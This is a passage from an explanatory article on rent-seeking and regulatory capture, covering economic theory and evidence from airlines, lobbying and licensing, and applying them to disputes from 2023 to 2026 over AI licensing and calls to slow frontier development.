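# Rent-seeking and accusations of regulatory capture in debates over AI licensing

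## What are rent-seeking and regulatory capture?

Rent-seeking is spending resources to win a transfer, often through government, instead of creating value. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Both terms come up in debates over artificial intelligence (AI) because some of the companies that build the most capable models have asked governments to regulate them, and critics suspect these companies of wanting rules that their rivals cannot meet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for example, called for licensing in 2023. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that AI rules may drift towards the preferences of concentrated industry groups, which have more money and more at stake than the general public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology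 companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

### Rents and the cost of winning them

An economic rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. A driver who earns 260 dollars a day but would keep driving for 200 collects a rent of 60 dollars a day. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, an entry on the economist who worked out the theory of rent-seeking, equivalently defines a producer's rent as what the producer receives minus the least they would have accepted. Many rents are harmless, such as those in a gifted singer's fees. The rents at issue here are mostly extra profits that exist because a rule limits competition.

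Suppose buyers want Q = 100 − P units of some service at price P, and each unit costs 40 to supply. Competition holds the price at 40, and buyers take 60 units. The government then requires a licence and issues so few that the price rises to 46 and sales fall to 54. Buyers valued the six unsold units at more than they cost to supply. The surplus on those units runs from almost 6 down to almost nothing, so the loss is 6 × 6 ÷ 2 = 18, which forms a triangle on a supply-and-demand diagram. Buyers pay 6 more for each of the 54 units still sold, so 6 × 54 = 324 passes from them to the licence holders. This transfer is the rent, and it forms a rectangle on the diagram.

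Until the 1960s economists counted only the 18 as a loss to society, because the 324 had merely changed hands. This made monopoly look almost harmless. In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) recalls two estimates of the loss for the United States, both below 0.1 per cent of national product. Arnold Harberger, who had made one of them, was amazed at his own result. The finding was awkward for economists, who had spent decades denouncing monopoly. Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) opens with Robert Mundell's warning that, unless economists re-examined their tools, someone would conclude that "economics has ceased to be important".

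One explanation was that firms sheltered from competition grow lazy and let their costs rise. Tullock doubted it, since an owner keeps a dollar of profit whether or not the firm has rivals. He proposed instead that firms had already spent money to get that protection. If a monopoly would bring in $100 and a firm can drive out its competitors by spending $99, it will spend the $99, and its accounts will show a profit of $1. The monopoly looks trivial in the statistics because the firm spent nearly all of the gain on getting it.

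Firms will therefore spend real resources to win or defend the 324. They hire lawyers and lobbyists and use up executives' time, which could have produced something else. If the contenders spend 200 between them, society has lost 218, whichever firms get the licences. Consumers who organise to stop the scheme add their own costs to the total.

Tullock compared all this with theft. A stolen radio still works, so the theft itself only moves wealth from one person to another. But thieves put time and tools into stealing, and householders spend money on locks. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, stress that would-be thieves commit their time and tools before anyone knows which of them will succeed. The jurist Richard Posner completed the analogy with a thief who takes three radios and drops one on the way out. The broken radio corresponds to the triangle. A referee for the *American Economic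 Review* advised Tullock to remove the comparison with theft. Three journals rejected the article before the *Western Economic Journal* accepted it and added "Theft" to the title.

Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, distinguishes rent-seeking from other pursuits of high returns. A firm that spends heavily on a better product also hopes for unusual profits, but this is not rent-seeking because its customers get the product. He also excludes bribes because he considers them transfers, in which the official gains what the briber gives up.

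Anne Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), seven years after Tullock's article set out the idea, though she was unaware of his work. She studied countries that rationed imports by licence, where what people did to get licences depended on how officials allocated them. Where a factory's allocation rose with its capacity, owners built plant they didn't need. Where every applicant got a proportional share, too many small wholesalers entered the business, each handling less than it efficiently could. Where officials decided case by case, firms moved to the capital, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes. Krueger was less willing than Tollison to assume that bribes waste no resources, because people compete for the official posts that attract bribes. They acquire degrees to get these posts, and some stay unemployed while they wait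 for an appointment.

In her model, a country grows food, exports some of it and imports consumer goods. Labour is the only input, and people can farm, distribute imports or seek import licences. A quota makes distribution pay better than farming, so people leave the farms to seek licences until the average income of everyone in the licence business, with or without a licence, falls to the farm wage. Suppose farm work pays 10, ten people can handle all the imports under the quota, and distribution brings in 150. Five more people will leave the farms to compete for licences, because 150 shared among fifteen is 10 each. Imports stay the same, but the country loses the food those five would have grown, worth 50. That loss equals the rent, which is the 150 from distribution less the 100 that the ten distributors could have earned on farms.

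With open competition for licences, the waste equals the value of the rents and adds to the ordinary loss from restricting trade. The waste is somewhat less where each additional farm worker produces less than the one before. Krueger put the rents from government controls in India at about 7 per cent of national income, and those from import licences in Turkey at about 15 per cent of national product. She argued that a government that rations permissions must either let everyone compete, which wastes effort, or restrict who may compete, which means openly choosing favourites. She added that most people who compete for rents do not think of themselves as rent seekers.

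### How much of the prize gets spent

Rent dissipation is the share of a rent that competitors use up in trying to win it. In Krueger's model the share is 100 per cent. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, a working paper published as a journal article the following year, explicitly assumed full dissipation and based a method of measurement on it. He assumed that anyone can compete to become a monopolist, that the costs of competing are constant, and that contenders keep spending until the last dollar adds just one dollar to the expected value of winning. Ten bidders for a privilege worth $100,000 would then spend $10,000 each. In the licence example, the full social cost becomes 18 + 324 = 342, nineteen times the old figure.

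When Posner applied his own formula to Harberger's numbers, the cost of monopoly in American manufacturing rose from 0.1 per cent of national product to about 3.4 per cent. He then told readers not to take the result seriously. Harberger had inferred monopoly prices from high rates of profit, but if firms spend their monopoly profits on getting the monopoly, high profits are not a reliable sign of monopoly prices. The assumption that firms spend their profits this way has lasted partly because it is convenient. As Tollison observes, it means researchers need only estimate the area of the rectangle that represents monopoly profits.

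In 1980 Tullock published a model in which dissipation need not be complete. It describes what economists now call a contest, a situation in which, as Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, puts it, people fight over property rights instead of trading. Take n identical rivals and a prize worth V. Each rival wins with a probability equal to its share of total spending, and nobody gets their money back. A rival that spends x while the others together spend Y can expect to gain

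V · x/(x + Y) − x.

It stops adding to x when another unit of spending would raise its expected winnings by exactly one unit, which happens when V · Y/(x + Y)² = 1. Identical rivals spend alike, so Y = (n − 1)x, and each of them spends V(n − 1)/n². Their total spending is V(n − 1)/n. With a prize of 100:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
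| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

In the licence example, where 324 is at stake, two rivals would spend a total of 162 and ten would spend about 292. The total approaches V as the number of rivals grows, so Posner's assumption fits a contest that anyone can enter. With only a few contenders, society wastes less and a good part of the rent survives as profit.

Real spending seems to be lower still. Hillman and Long report that Tullock found the lobbying he could observe surprisingly small compared with the rents at stake. Part of his explanation was that voters punish open gifts, which forces governments to create rents by clumsy and indirect means. For example, a city that cannot easily pay bus drivers to stay at home can keep them driving nearly empty buses. He also pointed out that many rents benefit a whole group. A barrier to entry protects every established firm, including those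 that did not help lobby for it, so each has a reason to leave the lobbying to the others.

Nobody has good figures on rent-seeking, because most of the spending is hard to observe and people who obtain rents tend to attribute them to their own talent. A rule can do harm even if little was spent on lobbying for it. In the licence example, buyers lose the 18 and hand over the 324 even if the lobbying cost almost nothing.

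The spending may continue after the government has made the rule. Tollison calls what holders of a privilege spend to keep it "rent protection." Econlib's entry describes Tullock's 1975 argument that the price of an asset comes to include the rents attached to it. Someone who buys a licensed business from its first owner therefore pays for the privilege up front and earns only an ordinary return. That buyer never had a windfall but would lose money if the rule were repealed, and so will fight repeal.

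### Regulatory capture

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, asked why governments create such prizes. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he started from the state's power to coerce, which even its most powerful citizens lack. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit, whereas the usual view was that governments regulated to protect the public. The article does not use the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, though readers have identified the article with that idea ever since.

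Stigler listed what an industry might want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new firms, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. He thought most industries would prefer entry control to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Refiners preferred them to cash, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He did not assume that the largest firms always benefit most, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original quotas, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, compared with 3.8 per cent for the largest.

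Stigler's main statistical evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to the roads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where the average rail journey was long, so that trucks threatened the railways less. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. This is strong evidence that the railways' interests influenced the limits, but it does not show that the railways controlled the policy. Farmers also got their way, and a legislature acting in the public interest would consider the condition of the roads. An essay in ProMarket, the magazine of the University of Chicago centre named after Stigler, lists overclaiming first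 among the article's weaknesses and singles out the words "as a rule".

Stigler had in mind entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain strict rules to keep competitors out. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss also describe what they call corrosive capture, in which firms weaken, delay or prevent rules that would bind them. One of their examples is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. The book's concluding chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, says that corrosive capture is probably now considerably more common than attempts to extend regulation. It adds that capture comes in degrees. A rule that industry has skewed in its own favor may still leave the public better off than no rule would, in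 which case repealing it would be a mistake.

One form of capture makes rules stricter and the other makes them laxer, so the accusation is easy to make. A critic can call a strict rule that benefits an industry a barrier to entry, or a lax one corrosion. Carpenter and Moss therefore argue that anyone alleging capture must show that the outcome serves the firms at the public's expense, and that the firms deliberately sought it and had enough influence to account for at least an appreciable part of the change in policy. The critic must also say what the public interest was, specifically enough for someone else to refute the claim.

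Evidence that a firm gained from a regulation does not meet this standard. Every regulation redistributes income, so someone always gains, and the gain may result from a mistake or be a side effect of a sensible policy. Evidence of motive does not meet the standard either. Historians of capture have long quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would eventually adopt the railroads' views. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records one interested man's prediction and is not evidence of what the commission later did. They concede that their standard may miss some real cases, since firms seldom document their efforts to push policy away from the public interest.

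Rent-seeking therefore need not end in capture. The term refers to what firms spend and for what purpose, whether or not they succeed. In the contest with ten rivals, nine lose, and the 81 units they spent are gone. A legislature can also turn all ten away, in which case all their spending is wasted and policy does not change.

Some lobbying by interested firms is neither rent-seeking nor regulatory capture. If the six units that the licence limit removed from the market had been causing accidents that cost bystanders 200, the limit would leave society 182 better off, minus the cost of lobbying. It would still cost 18 in lost sales and move 324 from buyers to licence holders. Firms that campaigned for it would have helped bring about a beneficial rule, even if they did so for the money. But if a simple safety standard would have prevented the same accidents without limiting the number of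 sellers, the limit adds nothing to safety, and spending to get it instead of the standard is rent-seeking. Disputes about licensing are often about how it compares with the next-best rule.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle coined the term "bootleggers and Baptists", now the standard name for coalitions that support a regulation from a mix of moral and financial motives. In parts of the American South, the law closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists publicly supported the law on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited because their lawful competitors had to close that day. The two groups did not need to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat to voters, which the bootleggers could hardly have done, and the bootleggers had money to support politicians who kept the law in place.

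Such a coalition leaves both parts of the test for capture unresolved. Sunday closing may have reduced drunkenness or sent drinkers to worse liquor, and the bootleggers would have profited either way. Their profit also doesn't show that they brought the law about, since the Baptists might have won without them. Bootleggers gain when the state closes the shops but lose when it also sends police to raid their stills, so a Sunday law with no provision for raids would be better evidence of their influence than the fact that they supported it.

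## How strong is the evidence from other industries?

Critics of AI licensing rely on older research to argue that rent-seeking is costly, that lobbying is profitable, and that licences and compliance costs protect established firms. The evidence comes from import controls, tax law, energy policy, airlines and several other fields, and its quality varies.

### What rent-seeking costs

The best-known estimates are Krueger's for India and Turkey, and both rest on rough inputs. For India in 1964, Krueger added up the rents from five kinds of government control and got 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 per cent of national income. Import licences made up 10.3 billion of this. An Indian committee on corruption had estimated that a licence was worth 100 to 500 per cent of its face value, but Krueger cautiously valued the licences at 75 per cent of the value of the country's imports. She left out investment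 licences because she had no basis for valuing them.

For Turkey in 1968, Krueger had prices for a sample covering about a tenth of imports. The goods cost 1,443 million lira to land, including duties and charges, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. She allowed wholesalers a 50 per cent markup for their own costs, which left 1,404 million as the value of the import licences, more than two and a half times the 547 million the goods had cost before duties. Imports before duties came to 6 per cent of national income, so applying the sample's ratio to all imports put the rents at about 15 per cent of national product. The result depends heavily on the markup. A 100 per cent markup would reduce it to about 7.5 per cent.

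Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, estimated a far higher figure, 30 to 45 per cent of gross national product for 1980–81. They counted controls on labour markets, which Krueger had not, so the two Indian figures do not show that rent-seeking grew several-fold in sixteen years.

These figures measure what the privileges were worth to their holders. They equal the resources wasted only if competition used up the whole rent. Mohammad and Whalley assumed that it did, as an approximation, while Krueger, as Econlib points out, did not try to estimate the share used up. In Tullock's model, two equal rivals use up half the prize. If two equal rivals had competed for every Indian rent, the waste would have been about 3.7 per cent of national income, which is still a lot for a poor country.

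Some of the waste was real. Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger* recounts that Turkish exporters shipped stones and dumped them overboard to collect export subsidies. But how much of the total was wasted is unknown. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Corruption and the history of development economics* treats the value of the licences as an upper bound on rent-seeking.

Even the upper bound is disputed. In *The Opportunity Costs of Rent Seeking*, Cowen and Tabarrok argue that the usual measure of the loss is too low when rent-seeking absorbs a large part of an economy. If one thief becomes a plumber, the price of plumbing hardly changes, and customers pay him what the work is worth to them. But if all thieves did the same, plumbing would get cheaper and customers would gain. An economy that spends heavily on rent-seeking therefore loses these gains as well as the resources it spends.

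India and Turkey rationed a large share of what their businesses bought, and the percentages reflect how much those controls covered. Neither country is therefore a close comparison for a single licensing scheme.

### Whether lobbying pays

Tullock observed that firms spend little compared with the rents at stake, which economists call the Tullock paradox. When he raised it in 1972, American campaign spending was about $200 million, which at a normal rate of return could have bought favours worth at most $300 million. The government spending and regulatory costs at stake totalled hundreds of billions of dollars.

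Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found that the gap between political contributions and the value of the policies at stake had persisted for three decades. In 2000, defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, while the government bought about $134 billion of equipment and services from the industry. Thomas Stratmann estimated that the sugar industry's contributions turned what would have been a narrow defeat in a 1985 House vote into a comfortable win, which would mean that $192,000 brought the industry more than $5 billion over five years.

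If donations reliably earned returns like that, companies should give far more than they do. Of the 500 largest American companies, 40 per cent had no political action committee, the body through which a company's managers can pool donations. Only 4 per cent of the committees' contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit of $10,000, and the average was $1,700. Ansolabehere and his co-authors concluded that most political giving resembles giving to charity. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, and their average donation was about $115, too little for a donor to expect a subsidy in return.

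They also reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether contributions change how members of Congress vote. About three-quarters of the estimates showed no statistically significant effect, or an effect in the wrong direction. Their own test used the 0-to-100 scores that the United States Chamber of Commerce gave House members for voting in line with its positions between 1978 and 1994. When they compared each member's scores only with that member's scores in other years, the effect of contributions disappeared. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican, by contrast, raised a district's score by more than 30 points.

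Investors seem to have been just as sceptical that campaign contributions buy valuable favours. If they did, new limits on contributions should have moved the share prices of the heaviest donors, but *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Campaign Contributions* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda, 2004) concluded that investors did not believe contributions earned such high returns.

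This is good evidence about campaign contributions but weaker evidence about lobbying. In 1997–98, interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as they contributed through their political action committees. Looking at votes can also miss earlier influence, since most bills die in committee and lobbyists can change a bill's wording before anyone votes on it. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025), a recent review, lists less visible means of influence, including charitable giving, political connections, the mobilisation of employees and "dark money" (political spending from undisclosed donors). If firms buy influence in these ways, the recorded sums are too low and the paradox is smaller than it looks.

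The most quoted figure on the other side comes from the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, which for one year let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) compared companies' tax savings with their lobbying spending and found a return of more than $220 for every dollar, or 22,000 per cent. Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009) reproduces a newspaper's account of the totals, in which 93 multinationals saved more than $62 billion after spending $283 million on lobbying.

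The division attributes the entire tax cut to lobbying, but some cut was likely anyway. The World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal, the European Union was imposing tariffs until Congress repealed it, and repeal would leave the Treasury with about $50 billion that politicians wanted to give back to business. A company with profits abroad could also use the holiday whether or not it had lobbied for it. The $220 therefore doesn't measure what a company would have lost if it hadn't lobbied. A licence that only its holder can use is different, because a firm that leaves the lobbying to others may end up without one.

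Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to isolate the effect of the lobbying. They measured how much more each firm spent on lobbying in 2003–04, when the holiday became politically possible, than in the previous two years. Firms with more money abroad had more reason to lobby and also more tax to save, which would make lobbying look effective even if it had achieved nothing. To avoid this problem, they used the ideology of the member of Congress to whom each firm had historically given the most. A firm whose main ally already favors tax cuts needs to spend less on persuasion, and they argue that the ally's views should not otherwise affect how much the firm brings home. For the median firm, an extra dollar of lobbying was associated with about $32 in tax savings, roughly a seventh of the earlier figure. They say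 their method was designed to produce an upper bound.

Even the $32 return comes from a campaign that won. Suppose ten industries each spend $1 million seeking a tax break and one of them gets a break worth $20 million. The winner's return is 1,900 per cent, but the ten together spent $10 million to gain $20 million, a return of 100 per cent, and nine of them lost everything they spent. A researcher who starts from a law that passed will see only the winner. Stephen Mazza, a co-author of the 22,000 per cent estimate, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009) that nobody knows whether such a return is normal, because what lobbying brings in is usually impossible to estimate. WFIT's radio report on the same research (2012) added that some companies probably lose money on lobbying.

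Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, avoided this problem by including policies that failed, even those that died in committee. She tracked 538 energy policies proposed in the Congress of 2007–08 as they moved between bills, and 45 of them (8.4 per cent) became law. Energy companies and their trade associations spent about $608 million on lobbying in those two years, yet on average lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by just 0.05 percentage points. This was partly because rival groups cancelled out a fifth of each other's direct effect.

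Lobbying still paid, with an average return of 137 to 152 per cent, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to an interested group, so even a small change in its chance of passage was valuable. A group lobbying alone would have to spend at least $3 million to raise that chance by 1.2 percentage points, but for a $500 million policy the increase is worth $6 million.

Kang's estimate is probably the best guide to what an ordinary lobbying campaign earns, though it depends on a model. Disclosure reports do not show how much a group spent on each policy, so she inferred the amounts by assuming that groups keep spending until another dollar of lobbying brings in just one more dollar of expected benefit. Firms may misjudge their lobbying, in which case the estimated returns would be wrong. The returns may also go to executives rather than to the company. Mother Jones' *New Study*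 reports research in which lobbying and political contributions were associated with higher executive pay but almost no improvement in company performance, except in banking and finance.

### Whether licences protect established firms

American airlines offer the clearest case. According to *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014), the industry persuaded Congress in 1938 to set up protective regulation under what became the Civil Aeronautics Board. Existing airlines kept their routes automatically. New airlines had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required their service, and the board applied this test so strictly that no new national ("trunk") airline entered for four decades. Over the same period, passenger traffic grew by about 14 to 16 per cent a year, while mergers reduced the original sixteen trunk airlines to eleven.

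The board also protected airlines from one another. A trunk carrier that wanted to fly a route another already served had to show that it would not harm the incumbent. In 1958, 23 of the hundred busiest city-pair routes were effectively monopolies, and two airlines shared each of another 57. The board let in small local carriers after the war but mostly confined them to feeder routes, and in 1978 they still accounted for less than a tenth of passenger miles.

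The board usually approved general fare increases and rejected discounts, and fares on many routes rose well above efficient levels. Airlines that flew only within California, and so escaped federal control of fares and entry, charged about half as much. California's busy routes may have been cheaper to serve anyway, so the board may not account for the whole difference. The airlines did not keep all the gains from higher fares. Because they could not compete on price, they competed in ways that left more seats empty, which reduced their profits. In the 1970s, the board adopted a fare formula based on planes being just 55 per cent full.

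Congress ended control of airline fares and entry in 1978 but kept federal safety standards for aircraft and operations. Borenstein and Rose report little evidence that economic and safety regulation had much effect on each other. The board had protected incumbents by asking whether the market needed another airline, which was a separate question from whether that airline was safe.

American states differ in which occupations they license, so researchers can compare licensed with unlicensed work, a comparison that a single national airline regulator does not allow. Kleiner and Soltas (2023) did this in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* and found that licensing raised wages by about 15 per cent and cut employment by about 29 per cent. Customers valued the work more highly, which made up for most of the rise in prices, but licensing still reduced the total value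 that workers and consumers got from the occupation by about 12 per cent. Workers bore most of this loss, because the higher wages did not fully compensate them for the training they needed to qualify. The study covers only occupations on which states disagree, so it is weak evidence about those that every state licenses, such as medicine, where the case for a licence is presumably stronger.

A rule can also favour large firms without requiring a licence. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used before and after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of such suppliers by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU. They tended to drop the smaller ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent, with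 Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of this had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention. The figures show a side effect of the law, not that Google or Facebook wanted it, and they don't measure the value of the extra privacy.

Drug approval is the usual example of a strict barrier that served the public. In the early 1960s the United States Food and Drug Administration withheld approval from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Established drug companies may well get approval more easily than newcomers, which looks like capture. But the test for capture that Daniel Carpenter developed with David Moss requires more than proof that a firm gained, and Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) offers another explanation. Its formal model shows that a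 regulator that is uncertain about new products and learns as it goes can favour older firms even if no firm has influenced it improperly. The model does not establish how often this happens. Requiring approval can also harm patients by delaying good drugs, which the thalidomide case does not show. These patients are much harder to identify than those harmed by a bad drug.

An AI licence could resemble either the economic or the safety side of airline regulation. A regulator that asked whether the market needed another frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, would have the power that the Civil Aeronautics Board used against new airlines. A regulator that approved every developer able to pass a safety test would have less power to keep newcomers out, though an expensive test could still drive out small firms. These cases show that entry rules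 can protect incumbents, but the effect varies too much between industries to estimate its size for AI from them, and none of the studies measures an AI licence.

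## Why do critics say AI licensing would protect the leading companies, and what are the replies?

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to a United States Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also asked senators not to slow down smaller companies, open-source projects or researchers working at a smaller scale. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier, so it would have been one of the first companies to need a licence and one of the best placed to get it.

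In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast sincere safety campaigners as the Baptists, and as the bootleggers, chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI vendors and protected them from startups and open-source competitors. In October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of trying to capture AI regulation, and warned that a handful of companies would end up controlling the technology. Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research group, said the same month that some large companies would rather not compete with open source and were stoking fears of human extinction to get laws that would damage it.

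Two years later the main target was Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". An opinion article in the Washington Examiner quoted the line approvingly. Amodei replied to Sacks a week later that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them.

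SB 53 is a disclosure law and requires no licence. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further in June 2026, proposing that a qualified third party test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the release of any model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, and it comes close to licensing. In August Sacks called it "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans get their driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in a queue for approval while China imposed no such delay (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

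### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 the dispute widened from licensing to the speed of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked frontier developers to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He said this would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, and on 21 September OpenAI called for standards led by the United States.

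Sacks accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", in a reply quoted in Erick Erickson's Alpena News column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). Other critics came from both left and right. Carney's *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) argued that big business had no need to capture these rules because it had created them. Noah's *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) supported regulation but opposed letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Some customers had already sued. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the four companies coordinated to slow development, potentially harming paid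 subscribers.

A cartel, unlike a barrier to entry, limits competition among companies already in the market. Tullock's contest model shows why those companies might want a cartel. If five equal companies compete for a prize worth 100, each spends 16 and can expect to gain 4. If all five agree to spend only 8, each still has a one-in-five chance of winning, and its expected gain rises to 12. But a company that secretly raises its spending to about 25 while the others keep to 8 can expect to gain almost 19, so the agreement will probably collapse unless somebody enforces it. AI companies have the same incentive to agree and then cheat, although their race is not rent-seeking, since it gives customers better models.

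Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspect that the call for a slowdown has more to do with how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are burning through money than with safety. Asking the government to enforce a slowdown agreement fits that suspicion, but it fits sincere concern equally well. A company that wanted more time for safety work would also ask for enforcement if it feared that rivals would use the pause to overtake it.

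A slowdown also doesn't protect the leaders if it binds only them, because the companies behind them catch up. The leaders would keep their lead only if the limit also held back their followers, for instance by capping how fast any company may improve its models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes "speed limits" on AI that improves itself among its five principles for legislation. Whether such limits would help or hurt Anthropic's rivals depends on which companies they cover.

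A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give AI developers a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" for sharing information about threats and coordinating defences (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). One such threat is foreign companies copying an American model by sending it millions of prompts (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). Developers would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before acting together, and would have to prove that they qualified for the safe harbor. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would stay illegal, as would coordination on anything other than the security risks the bill covers. The bill therefore doesn't appear to protect an agreement about how fast to train models, although critics sometimes treat it as legal cover for a slowdown.

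The bill dates from July, before Amodei's essay, but Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, noted in September that the effort had taken on new significance. Companies also have an ordinary reason to want the bill. Just Security describes in-house lawyers who will not let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems, and suggests that the obstacle may be greater for startups, which have less money for legal review.

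The case against licensing itself rests on four claims, which can be true or false independently of one another.

### Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms

Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in tests, audits and paperwork, whatever the size of the company. A firm with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the licence, while a firm with $40 million would spend half. The large firm might still support the rule, because losing a competitor could be worth more to it than $20 million.

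Defenders of regulation mostly accept that large companies can comply more easily than small ones. Kahn, who favours safety rules for AI, concedes that this is probably true of restaurant chains and food-safety law. The usual answer is to exempt small firms. According to Kahn, Amodei said in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Lawfare notes that Amodei had repeatedly insisted before then that regulation should spare young companies working behind the frontier.

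SB 53 shows how an exemption can work. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A smaller company that trains a model of that size must still publish a basic report on it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A firm with $40 million in revenue would avoid most of the cost, or all of it if it trained only smaller models.

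Exempting smaller companies moves the problem to firms near the threshold. If the hypothetical $20 million licence applied only above $500 million in revenue, a company that crossed that line by a dollar would owe the full amount. At a 10% profit margin, it would need another $200 million in revenue to be as well off as before. It might stop growing, or sell itself to a larger company that already has a licence. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by phasing in duties, as SB 53 partly does.

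Who gets relief also depends on what the threshold measures. A revenue threshold exempts a well-funded laboratory with no sales, however dangerous its models are. A computing threshold, which Amodei proposed for mandatory testing, covers that laboratory but gives no relief to a small company that trains a large model. The exemption in SB 53 therefore answers complaints about that bill better than it answers complaints about the testing proposal.

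Neither kind of threshold settles the objection from developers of open-weight models, who publish a model's trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. Some of these developers, such as Meta, are far too large for any exemption. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. A company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it, but a developer that has published the weights cannot recall the copies. A regulator would therefore have reason to demand more proof of safety before an open release, and the same rule would burden open developers more than closed ones.

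The extra burden may be justified, since a mistaken open release cannot be undone. But it would also help companies that sell access to closed models. Erickson says that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and that the gap will close "unless Washington keeps it open". Amodei told his critics that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much proof an open developer would need, and Amodei's statement does not settle that.

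Critics also disagree about which rules protect incumbents. Erickson complains that Amodei proposes audits, which large companies can easily afford, but says nothing about product liability, which would cost Anthropic more because it grows with the harm a product does. The Washington Examiner article lists new liability costs among the barriers Anthropic uses to keep competitors out. Liability could protect large companies or burden them, depending on whether small firms can get insurance, but a critic who counts both its presence and its absence as signs of capture would accuse Anthropic whatever it proposed.

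### A licence keeps out new companies

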